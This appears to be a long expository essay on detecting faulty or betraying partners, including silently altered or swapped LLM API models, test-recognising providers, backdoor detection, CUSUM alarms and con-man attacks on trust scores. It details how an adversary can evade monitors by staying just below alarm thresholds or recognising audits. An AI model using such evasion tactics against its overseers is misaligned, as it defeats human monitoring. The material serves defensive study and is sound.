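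Known-answer tests are weakest against a partner that misbehaves only on a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, 1,000 tests drawn from the same kinds of task have a 9.5% chance of including it. If the trigger is a secret phrase invented by an attacker, the tests will practically never contain it. When a partner passes *n* tests in a row, the observer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3/*n*. After 300 passes the rate could still be 1%, which is high if one failure can ruin the observer.

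The partner must also be unable to recognise the tests. The observer can ensure this by picking real tasks at random after the partner has answered them, so the partner can't know in advance which ones will be checked. The observer then works out the results itself and compares them with the partner's before using the partner's work. This takes more effort than reusing old tasks with known answers.

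Tests with known answers can expose faulty processors. Some defective chips return wrong results for certain calculations without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A sound processor gives the right answer to an arithmetic problem every time, apart from extremely rare disturbances, so a single repeatable mismatch is almost conclusive evidence of a defect. The tests also need little disguise, because a chip has no motive to behave better when someone is watching.

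A test can find a defect only under the conditions that trigger it. Suppose a defect spoils one in a million runs of a particular instruction. A test that repeats the instruction three million times has a 95% chance of finding the defect, and a modern processor can do this in a fraction of a second. But if the defect appears only with certain numbers, or when the chip is hot, a test that uses other numbers on a cool chip will never find it. An operator can take a machine out of service for a long and varied test, which covers more conditions, or run short tests between normal jobs, which leave less time for a new defect to do damage.

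### Has someone replaced the model?

Companies that use a language model usually reach it through an interface on the provider's servers, so they can't inspect it. The provider may replace the model with a cheaper one or alter it by mistake, and an intruder may tamper with it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

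Faults can persist for a long time when nobody is testing for them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at the AI company Anthropic that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

An observer could ask the model questions with known answers, but a slightly altered model may still get most of them right. Newer tests compare the whole pattern of its answers with an earlier or trusted sample. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the model's interface and from a reference copy, then count how often pairs of answers have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position.

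Suppose two answers from the same source, either the interface or the reference copy, match in 12 positions on average, while an answer from one source and an answer from the other match in only 9. The test adds the averages for the two sources and subtracts twice the average between them, which gives 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the interface served the reference model, the expected result would be zero. To estimate how large a result could arise by chance, the test can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate each time.

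With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% in simulations. The simulated changes included watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

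Answers can differ without being worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how much two endpoints' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed (*R*² = 0.39). An observer alerted by such a test should check the quality of the model's work before deciding to leave.

Small changes remain hard to detect from text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. When they tried model equality testing on smaller quantized models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually at close to its 5% false alarm rate. The median that Gao and colleagues reported is therefore a poor guide to how well the test will detect a particular change in a particular model. Asking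 the model for its name is also unreliable, since a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama defeated this check for all three models that Cai and colleagues tried.

An observer with its own copy of the model can make a more detailed comparison. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the rank-based uniformity test takes one answer from the interface and typically 100 from the local copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the interface's answer among the others. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test can't be used on models whose weights are secret, because it requires a local copy.

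### Cheap tests that can run every hour

A test must be cheap enough to repeat often if it is to give early warning. Log-probability tracking, the method in the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the model a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply. Some interfaces also return the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over two sets of requests.

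Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five models. They measured accuracy as the probability that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
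| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

They then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. Most of the endpoints with suspected changes served models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

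The results amount to about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or one per roughly 10,000 hourly checks. Shiryaev's rule requires a rate like this, which observers seldom have. But this rate includes changes of every kind, most of which may be harmless, so the rate of dangerous changes could be far lower.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the text of a model's reply. It searches for prompts, called border inputs, for which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens.

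These prompts are so sensitive because of a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The model gives each possible token a score, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/temperature). Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a small change to the model raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is detectable only with a very large sample. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. If the scores had been far apart, the same change would have had no visible effect at the lower temperature.

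B3IT sends the model five such questions three times each and compares the answers with a reference sample. If an unchanged model picks between two tokens with equal probability, it gives the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. It does so on all five questions only about once in 1,000 checks. Using several questions keeps false alarms rare even with only three answers per question. In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price.

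Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one model to a different model. After a change, B3IT may have to search for new border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same fixed set of prompts for every model.

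These field trials were designed to find lasting changes, not to raise the alarm as fast as possible. The B3IT trial counted a change only if the difference persisted for at least four days. If an observer waited that long for confirmation, an intruder who waits four days on average would act first 63% of the time. Log-probability tracking compared two consecutive sets of 24 hourly checks. If it needs a full day of new data, the same intruder would act first 22% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement, which would detect a large change after fewer checks.

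Some of these tests may detect a backdoor that known-answer tests would miss. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually has to retrain the model, which also changes its answers to unrelated prompts. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of retraining, and Gao and colleagues could detect training on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. So the observer could, in principle, notice the tampering before anyone uses the trigger. But neither study included a backdoor, and log-probability tracking had more trouble with a common retraining method that makes much smaller changes to the weights. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor if the reference sample comes from a model that already had it.

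### Resellers, and providers that recognise the test

Many customers reach models through a relay, a company that resells access to them. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this by asking simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as asking for a random number. Language models pick some numbers more often than others, and which numbers they pick most often differs between models.

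The test calculates a *p*-value for each question, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the relay is honest. It then combines the *p*-values, giving most weight to the strongest evidence, so one revealing question is enough. If four questions show nothing (*p* = 0.5) and the fifth gives *p* = 0.001, the combined value is 0.005, whereas a simple average would be 0.4.

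Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, treating each as a possible substitute for every other. They report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests per audit, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. The audit allows a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest relay, which is acceptable for a single test. An observer that ran it every day would get about 18 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring would need a much stricter limit.

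The audit can also reject a relay that serves the right model with different settings or hidden instructions. Miao and colleagues found that even minor differences of this kind led to rejection for some models. The observer can't tell from the answers alone whether the relay has replaced the model, changed its settings or connected it to a search tool.

A relay could make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends a random 10% of requests there, the difference between the two patterns of answers shrinks to a tenth, and the observer needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it. Miao and colleagues' method can estimate the share of requests sent to the cheaper model from the mixture of answers, but only if the relay treats audit questions like any others.

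A provider may treat test requests differently from ordinary ones. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get a cheaper one. A test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply is also easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider who cheated this way would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and greater damage to its reputation if customers found out. That risk may deter an established company but is unlikely to deter an intruder. Providers can also block a test without meaning to cheat. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for some models that customers reached through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible for those models there.

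Stronger guarantees require the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, which would let the provider attest to the model it has loaded. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-weight model, which is small by current standards. Until providers offer something faster, the observer can make its tests harder to recognise by using prompts that resemble its normal work, although each check then costs more.

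### Partners that assess themselves

A partner often has earlier and better evidence of its own faults than any observer does. A delivery robot can measure its battery, and a program can record how often it runs out of memory. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use this evidence by letting the provider of a service decide whether it is fit to do a task. Customers broadcast requests. Each provider keeps a score *w* between 0 and 1 for each customer and kind of task, and accepts a task only if the score is at least 0.5.

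In the original version, a success raises the score by a tenth of its distance from 1, and a failure lowers it by the same amount, so a high score falls very slowly. A provider with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.89 after one failure and needs 17 failures in a row to fall below 0.5. The plain Beta score has the same weakness.

In the new version, the provider checks the quality of its latest result after each task, on a scale from −10 to 10. If the quality is zero or below, the provider marks itself as bad and stops accepting requests for work of acceptable quality or better. It still takes requests from customers who will accept lower quality, and one positive result removes the mark.

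Lygizou and Kalles tested the rule in simulations with 100 providers and 500 customers. When each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type, such as from good to bad, customers gained about two points more per interaction with the new version than with the old. After the first interaction, they also did better than customers who used FIRE, an established model in which customers choose providers from their own experience and other agents' reports. The new rule was less useful when providers' quality drifted by small amounts than when it changed suddenly, and with drift FIRE caught up and eventually did slightly better.

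Because the rule acts on a single result, a sound partner that fails one task in ten would mark itself as bad after every failure. In the simulation, customers could turn to other providers or accept worse service, but an observer with only one partner would often have to go without service. The rule also acts only after a bad result, so some customer bears the first loss. A partner could avoid that by running known-answer tests on itself between tasks.

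This all assumes that the partner is honest, as Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge. An opportunist has no reason to withdraw from a task it intends to cheat on, and an intruder can switch the self-check off or make it report no problems. The observer could guard against simple tampering by including the self-check in the software that attestation measures. The observer would then know that the partner had started with the check intact, but an intruder who took over the running program could still ignore the result.

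## Partners that choose when to betray

An opportunist, unlike a worn component, chooses when to fail. It may cheat when a task is valuable or the relationship is nearly over, or it may cheat steadily at a rate low enough to pass for bad luck. Its choice depends partly on how quickly the observer reacts, so an observer that sets an alarm also has to work out what behaviour the alarm encourages.

### When cheating pays

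Suppose an honest partner makes a profit of 1 per interaction and values each later interaction 5% less than the one before. (A 5% chance that the relationship ends after each interaction gives the same arithmetic.) Honest work is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which comes to 20. If the partner cheats, it makes an extra profit *g* per interaction, but the observer drops it after *D* interactions. Cheating is then worth (1 + *g*) × (1 − 0.95ᴰ)/0.05, which exceeds 20 when

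*g* > 0.95ᴰ / (1 − 0.95ᴰ)

The next table applies this to the earlier CUSUM alarms, which take 16, 29 or 42 interactions to detect a drop in reliability from 0.9 to 0.7. A partner that causes this drop on purpose deliberately fails in an extra 20% of interactions, so its average extra profit per interaction is a fifth of what it makes from each deliberate failure.

| Alarm | Interactions before the observer drops the partner | Extra profit per interaction at which cheating pays | Extra profit per deliberate failure |
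|---|---|---|---|
| At the first cheat | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 3 | 16 | 0.79 | 3.9 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 5 | 29 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 7 | 42 | 0.13 | 0.7 |

(Delays vary by chance, which makes cheating slightly less attractive than the table suggests.)

A slow alarm therefore gives a partner a reason to cheat. With *h* = 7, a partner gains from cheating even if each deliberate failure brings in less than its normal profit on one task. The earlier cost calculation put the best threshold at about 6.3, but it assumed that the partner changes once in 5,000 interactions regardless of the threshold. If the partner may be an opportunist, a higher threshold can also make changes more frequent, so the best threshold is lower.

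A partner that knows when the relationship will end has even less to lose, because in the last interaction it has no future profit at stake and any gain from cheating is worth taking. A slower alarm lets the partner cheat safely for longer. If the observer needs 29 interactions to notice, the partner can start cheating 29 interactions before the end, and the relationship will usually be over before the alarm.

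### How much cheating an alarm tolerates

The CUSUM designed for a drop to 0.7 tends to fall unless the partner fails more than 18.6% of the time. An honest partner fails 10% of the time, so an opportunist can add some betrayals without making the CUSUM tend to rise.

Suppose the partner knows the observer's test and can succeed whenever it wants to. With *h* = 5 it can begin with four failures in a row, which take the sum to 4.39. After that it waits until there is room for another failure below the threshold, which works out at one failure for every 4.4 successes. Over 1,000 interactions it can fail 189 times without ever raising the alarm, where an honest partner would fail about 100 times. At $10 a task, the 89 extra failures cost the observer $890. A partner that simply dropped to 0.7 would cost about $58 before the alarm. (A partner that also fails by accident has to leave some room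 for that, so 189 is an upper limit.)

Lowering the threshold hardly helps. The partner can fail 188 times with *h* = 3 and 191 times with *h* = 7, because the threshold limits only the burst of failures at the start. The observer does better with a CUSUM designed to detect a smaller drop in reliability, to 0.85. Its statistic tends to fall only while the partner's failure rate is below 12.4%. With the same mean time to false alarm, this test lets the partner fail about 130 times in 1,000 interactions instead of 189, but it takes about 37 interactions to detect a sudden drop to 0.7, compared with 29.

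The observer can also count failures over long periods and end the relationship if the total at the end of any period is too high. Economists call this a review strategy. An honest partner fails 120 times or more in 1,000 interactions only about 2% of the time, so a limit of 119 allows an opportunist just 19 more failures than an honest partner averages. But a partner that dropped to 0.7 at the start of the period would need about 400 interactions to exceed that limit, so the observer should run the CUSUM alongside the review. The CUSUM also protects against a partner that saves its extra failures until just before the review, because starting from a sum of zero, it allows at most seven failures in the last 20 interactions.

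The review depends on an accurate estimate of the honest failure rate. A partner whose true success rate has always been 0.88 will exceed the limit about half the time without cheating.

### Judging a detector by the worst undetected loss

Engineers who protect factories and waterworks face a similar opponent. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who has taken over a sensor or a pump, knows exactly how the detector works, and keeps the detector's output just below the alarm threshold.

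Researchers often compare detectors with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of false alarms. The curve can't rank detectors against this attacker, who adjusts the attack to stay below whatever threshold the operator sets, so the share caught is always zero. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the greatest damage per unit of time that an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. By this measure, the CUSUM designed for a drop to 0.85 is better than the one designed for a drop to 0.7, because it allows a third as many extra failures at the same rate of false alarms.

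The paper shows why a test needs a memory of past readings. If a test judges each sensor reading separately, the attacker can falsify every reading by just under the threshold indefinitely. A CUSUM subtracts a small allowance from each deviation and adds up the rest. The attacker can use up the whole threshold once, but can then falsify each reading only by the size of the allowance. Most earlier work that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used tests without a memory.

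Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. The attacker made a tank's sensor report a lower level than the true one, so the inlet stayed open too long. The tank would overflow if the gap between the true and reported levels reached 0.3 metres. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the test without a memory could prevent an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. The CUSUM prevented it with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. They consider that rate tolerable, though it means about eight false alarms a day.

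A more accurate model of normal behaviour also slows the attacker. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the filters (a pH below 5). This took less than three minutes when the detector used either of two simpler models, and more than five when it used the most detailed model. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against all of them. A linear model had earlier caught every attack that Urbina and colleagues tried, but none of those attacks had been designed to evade it. An observer that tests its alarm only on simulated faults could easily overestimate how well the alarm would detect a deliberate betrayal.

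### Cheating in cycles

An agent can also exploit a trust score by cheating once, rebuilding the score with good work and cheating again. Salehi-Abari and White (2009) call this the con-man attack in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*. They give the example of an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and still keeps a rating above 90%.

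Salehi-Abari and White later calculated how many good acts the con-man needs between cheats, in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010). For the Beta score, it needs *T*/(1 − *T*), where *T* is the score the con-man wants to restore. A con-man that cheats whenever its score reaches 0.9 therefore needs nine good acts per cheat in every cycle. The next table compares this with three other established trust models, which run from −1 to 1, so a trust value of 0.8 in those models corresponds to a Beta score of 0.9. The figures are rounded up to whole interactions.

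| Trust model | Good acts per cheat |
|---|---|
| Beta score | 9 |
| Regret | 9 at most |
| FIRE, forgetting quickly | 5 |
| FIRE, forgetting slowly | 8 |
| Yu and Singh, mild penalties | 3 |
| Yu and Singh, harsh penalties | 18 |

The con-man doesn't need to know any of the observer's settings for the Beta score and Regret, but it does for the other two. The FIRE results also show a drawback of forgetting old evidence. Forgetting helps the observer react to a fault, but it also erases the last cheat sooner, so the con-man needs fewer good acts to recover.

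These scores can still reflect a partner's average behavior accurately. In the 2009 simulations, a partner that cheated after every five good acts settled at a trust value of 0.66 under Regret, which is about the average of five successes and one failure on that scale. A partner that cheats once in ten interactions succeeds 90% of the time, so its Beta score should be 0.9. An honest partner with the same score fails just as often. The con-man does more damage only if it saves its failures for the most valuable tasks, or if the observer accepts a lower score than an honest partner would earn. If the observer accepts 0.8, for example, the con-man needs only four good acts per cheat and can fail 20% of the time.

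#### A trust score that remembers betrayals

Salehi-Abari and White propose AER, a scheme that makes each betrayal harder to repair than the last. It builds on the Yu and Singh model, in which every success closes a fixed share of the gap between the current trust value and 1, and every failure widens the gap. *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) derives the formula for recovery. If each success closes 5% of the gap and the penalty is 30%, a failure divides the gap by 0.7, and seven successes repair the damage because 0.95⁷ is just under 0.7.

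AER changes both numbers after each failure, so penalties grow and recovery slows. With these starting values and a 10% adjustment, the con-man needs 13 good acts after its first cheat, then 26, 54, 122 and about 300 after the next four. The con-man can always win back the observer's trust, but any fixed cycle of good acts and cheating eventually stops working.

However, AER punishes accidents in the same way as betrayals. In the 2009 simulations, an early version of the scheme eventually distrusted every con-man, including one that cheated only once in 41 interactions. That partner succeeded almost 98% of the time, far more often than the honest partner in the running example. An honest partner that fails 10% of the time would soon need hundreds of successes in a row, which it would practically never achieve. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they included no honest partner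 that sometimes failed by accident. AER is suitable only when the observer can tell a betrayal from an accident, for example because the partner kept a payment and delivered nothing.

Salehi-Abari and White also say they don't aim to catch the first betrayal, since they see no reliable way to tell a cooperative partner from one that will later be tempted. Their scheme limits only how often the partner can betray again.

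### Using price and other context

An opportunist's failures depend on its incentives, so the circumstances of the next interaction can help predict its outcome. Suppose a seller fails in 10% of its sales. Expensive items account for 60% of the failures but only 15% of the successes. By Bayes' theorem, the next sale has a 31% chance of failure if the item is expensive and a 5% chance if it isn't. The observer knows the price in advance, so it can refuse an expensive sale before losing anything.

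Liu and Datta (2012) built a trust model on this idea in *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model*. In their model, the state is the outcome of a transaction and the evidence is its context, whereas ordinary hidden Markov models of trust treat outcomes as evidence about a hidden state. The model learns from past transactions how often good and bad outcomes follow each other and what the context looked like in each case, then uses the context of the next transaction to predict its outcome. It selects features by how much each one reduces uncertainty about past outcomes.

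Liu and Datta tested the model on sales from Allegro, a Polish auction site, using 150 sellers with more than 100 past transactions each. The features were the difference between an item's price and the average for its category, the number of items the seller had already sold, and the seller's reputation at the time. The model missed fewer bad transactions and gave fewer false warnings than an ordinary hidden Markov model, whereas changing an alarm threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

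They also created artificial sellers from real Allegro transactions. When a seller cheated once after every 8 to 12 honest sales, the new model again made fewer errors. When a seller was honest for the first half of its sales and dishonest for the rest, neither model caught the first several bad transactions, though the one that used context adapted sooner. When sellers cheated at random about 30% of the time, context still helped, but longer records improved the predictions only a little.

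The failure at the moment of change matters most here. Like other hidden Markov models, this one can't learn what cheating looks like from a clean record. If it had been trained only on the honest sales of the eBay sellers with the fake painting, it could not have linked high prices to fraud, and the observer would have had to supply that link. Treating every sale far above the seller's usual price as risky would give some warning, but it would also delay many honest sales.

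### Detecting a change of strategy

A partner's behaviour can change before its success rate does. An observer that can predict the partner's next move can watch for errors in those predictions instead of waiting for losses. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, an algorithm that does this in repeated games.

DriftER learns a model of how the other player responds to its actions and uses the model to choose its own best strategy. At each step it predicts what will happen, records whether the prediction was right, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. The top of the interval normally falls as correct predictions accumulate. If it rises for *n* steps in a row, DriftER flags a change in the other player's strategy and starts learning again.

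The choice of *n* depends on how often the other player makes mistakes or experiments. If this happens in at most 10% of steps, the probability of three errors in a row is at most 0.1³, or 0.001. In general, *n* should be about ln(*δ*)/ln(*ε*), where *ε* is the chance of such an error and *δ* is the acceptable chance that *n* errors in a row are accidental. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues present this as a guarantee that DriftER detects switches with high probability. As with other alarms, though, the chance of a false alarm grows over time, and a player that errs at random in 10% of steps will produce three errors in a row about once every 1,100 steps. The guarantee also assumes that the player doesn't change strategy while DriftER is still learning.

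Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, tested an earlier version of DriftER in PowerTAC, a simulated electricity market. A rival buyer offered up to 20 per unit of energy for the first 100 rounds and then raised its limit to 34. DriftER, which had learned to outbid the old limit, needed 33 rounds on average to detect the change. An earlier method, MDP-CL, which compares whole models of the opponent at fixed intervals, needed 85. When the rival's bids also varied at random, DriftER was the only one of three algorithms to make clearly more profit than the rival, although MDP-CL made about the same profit as DriftER. The detection times come from only ten runs with a single large change, so they are weak evidence of how DriftER would handle subtler strategies. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*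 (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper from the same group, reports that DriftER also outperformed earlier algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other.

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) also uses prediction errors to detect switches, with a running estimate of the error during play.

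#### Changes the observer never sees

An observer's own habits can hide a change in its partner. Suppose an observer always pays on delivery. Its partner would once have delivered good work even if paid in advance, but now does so only when paid on delivery. The observer keeps receiving good work, so it discovers the change only when it pays in advance, perhaps for a large order.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues recommend what they call drift exploration, which means occasionally trying other actions even after finding the best one. In this example, the observer could occasionally pay in advance for a small order. R-max#, an algorithm by Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, balances short-term gains against the need to eventually re-explore the opponent's behaviour. Exploring costs something each time, but a small prepaid order costs less than discovering the change on a large one.

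An opponent may also try to influence what the observer learns. DiGiovanni (2021) warns that another player can "teach" a learning agent false beliefs about how that player will behave, and that an agent that fails to adapt can keep losing at a steady rate for as long as the game lasts. A partner that knows about the small prepaid orders could deliver those honestly and wait to cheat on a large one. The observer's tests should therefore include some orders large enough to tempt the partner, as far as the observer can afford to lose them.

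### When an honest partner can become an opportunist

An honest company may be sold to a less scrupulous owner. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, analyses a partner whose character can change in this way without anyone else knowing. The partner is a government, and the observers are households that decide in each period whether to produce goods. A trustworthy government always taxes the goods at a fixed rate, while an opportunistic one can choose to confiscate them. In each period there is a small chance that one kind replaces the other.

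If governments could never change, an opportunistic government that was patient enough would imitate a trustworthy one forever, because a single confiscation would permanently reveal it as an opportunist. Phelan proves that, under mild conditions, this no longer holds if governments can change, however rarely. For some time after a betrayal, an opportunistic government decides at random whether to betray again. If it behaves well for long enough, households come to trust it fully, and then it betrays them with certainty.

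The opportunist has to be unpredictable at first. If households expected it to confiscate every time, it would gain by holding back, because a single period of restraint would convince them that a trustworthy government had taken over. If they expected it never to confiscate, they would keep producing even after a betrayal, so it would lose nothing by betraying them.

To see how trust recovers in the model, suppose households will produce as long as the risk of confiscation is at most 20%, and each kind of government has a 1% chance per period of being replaced by the other.

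| Periods since the last betrayal | Probability that the government is trustworthy | Risk of betrayal in this period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 37% | 20% |
| 14 | 89% | 11% |
| 15 | 99% | 1% |

The risk stays at 20% for the first 14 periods because an opportunist becomes more likely to strike as the chance that the government is one falls. Meanwhile, the amount at stake grows. If confiscation brings in ten times as much as the normal tax and the government has a discount factor of 0.95, about 9% of households produce immediately after a betrayal, 61% after seven quiet periods and all of them after 14.

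This model gives a reason to restore a partner's business gradually after a betrayal. It also predicts that a partner with a long clean record will rarely betray the observer, but that the stakes will be highest when it does. The model is less useful for deciding when to raise an alarm, because its households always recognise a confiscation. In the running example, an honest partner also fails by accident, so a single failure doesn't show whether a partner is honest.

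### Reducing the gain from betrayal

The incentive calculation suggests how to limit exposure. If a partner makes $1 profit on each task and the observer would drop it after one betrayal, its future business with the observer is worth $19. The partner gains from cheating whenever doing so would bring in more than $19 extra, however good its record is. An observer that gives the partner larger tasks as its trust score rises may pass this limit without noticing, because the score doesn't measure what the partner stands to lose.

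The observer can divide a large task into smaller ones, withhold payment until it has checked the work, or require a deposit that the partner forfeits if it cheats. A $100 deposit raises the limit from $19 to about $119. The deposit also protects the observer in the last interaction, when the partner has no future business to lose.

Salehi-Abari and White illustrate gradual limits with two bakeries that buy flour from the same mill. Each starts with 50 kg a day and doubles its order after ten good deliveries. The mill then sends bad flour. The first baker, Carol, goes back to 50 kg and repeats the cycle indefinitely. The second, Alice, cuts her order to 40 kg and waits twice as long before increasing it. She cuts the starting order again after each further betrayal and cancels the contract after five cycles. Alice loses less each time, although she still accepts bad flour on the day of each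 betrayal.

#### Giving valuable tasks more weight

The observer should also give more weight to evidence from valuable tasks. In the earlier example, where one task in four was worth ten times the others, an opportunist that failed 90% of the valuable tasks had the same 0.7 success rate as a faulty partner. Weighted by value, the opportunist's rate falls to 0.28, while the faulty partner's stays at 0.7.

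Weighting makes the score fluctuate more, because a few large tasks dominate it. With this mixture of tasks, 100 weighted outcomes are only about as informative as 41 equally weighted ones. Keeping separate records avoids this problem. A CUSUM run only on the valuable tasks, set to detect a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 with *h* = 5, raises the alarm after 3.6 valuable tasks on average, or about 14 interactions, compared with 29 for the CUSUM run on all tasks. It also raises false alarms about half as often, roughly once in 4,100 interactions. But the opportunist will usually have spoiled three valuable tasks before the alarm, and the test can't help an observer that the first spoiled task would ruin.

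#### Unpredictable audits

When the observer can't judge the work without an audit, it should choose which tasks to audit at random, as with known-answer tests, because a partner that knows which tasks won't be audited can cheat safely on them. If the observer audits a task with probability *a* and drops the partner when it finds cheating, the partner risks losing future profit worth 19, so it gains from cheating only if its extra profit exceeds 19 × *a*.

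| Extra profit from cheating on the task | Audit probability needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 19 | 100% |
| More than 19 | No probability is high enough |

The observer should therefore audit tasks in proportion to what the partner could gain from cheating on them. The table assumes that every audit finds any cheating in the task it checks. If audits miss half of the cheating, the observer needs twice as many. The table also assumes that the partner knows roughly how often the observer audits, so to deter cheating, the observer should announce the rate but keep secret which tasks it will audit.

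For the largest tasks, fear of losing future business is not enough to keep a partner honest, so the audit has to happen before the observer pays for the work or relies on it. Even an outcome test that raises an alarm at a single failure can't replace that audit, because the first outcome that distinguishes the partner from an honest one is the loss itself.

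## Using other agents' reports

If the partner also deals with other agents, it may cheat one of them before it cheats the observer, and that agent may pass on a warning. A witness is another agent that deals with the partner and reports what happened.

If ten observers each deal with the partner once a day and work alone with a CUSUM at *h* = 5, each needs 29 days to detect the drop from 0.9 to 0.7. If they pool their outcomes in one CUSUM, they reach 29 outcomes and detect the drop in three days. But false alarms then come about once in 210 days instead of once in 2,100, and each one affects all ten observers. Raising the threshold to about 7.3 restores the old false-alarm rate, but detection takes 44 outcomes, or between four and five days. At the earlier figure of $2 per interaction, the drop costs the group about $88, compared with $580 if they work alone.

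Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016) show in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* that, when witnesses are honest and false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible detection delay is inversely proportional to the number of witnesses who experience the change. Pooling their records also gives a better estimate of the partner's normal success rate. Combining ten records of 25 interactions each reduces the standard error from 0.06 to 0.02.

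Pooling reports this way assumes the partner treats everyone alike. If it cheats only one of the ten witnesses, pooling hides the change, just as it did when an intruder took over one of ten pooled partners. The group can instead run a separate CUSUM for each witness and add up the ten sums. Fellouris and colleagues show that, as false alarms become very rare, this detects the change about as fast as a test designed for the particular witnesses being cheated. At ordinary false alarm rates it is slower, because the total of ten fluctuating sums needs a higher threshold than a single sum.

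### How reports mislead

Suppose one of the ten witnesses reports a failure every day, whatever happened. Then 19% of the pooled outcomes are failures even if the partner is still reliable. This is just above the 18.6% at which the CUSUM starts to rise on average, so with *h* = 5 the test will usually raise a false alarm within a few weeks. A competitor who wants the partner's business has a reason to lie this way.

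False praise does less damage per witness, because a success lowers the sum much less than a failure raises it. If one of ten witnesses always reports success, the sum rises about a quarter more slowly after the partner's reliability drops to 0.7. With four such witnesses, the sum tends to fall. A dishonest partner can often find them, as the eBay sellers with the fake painting did when they rated each other.

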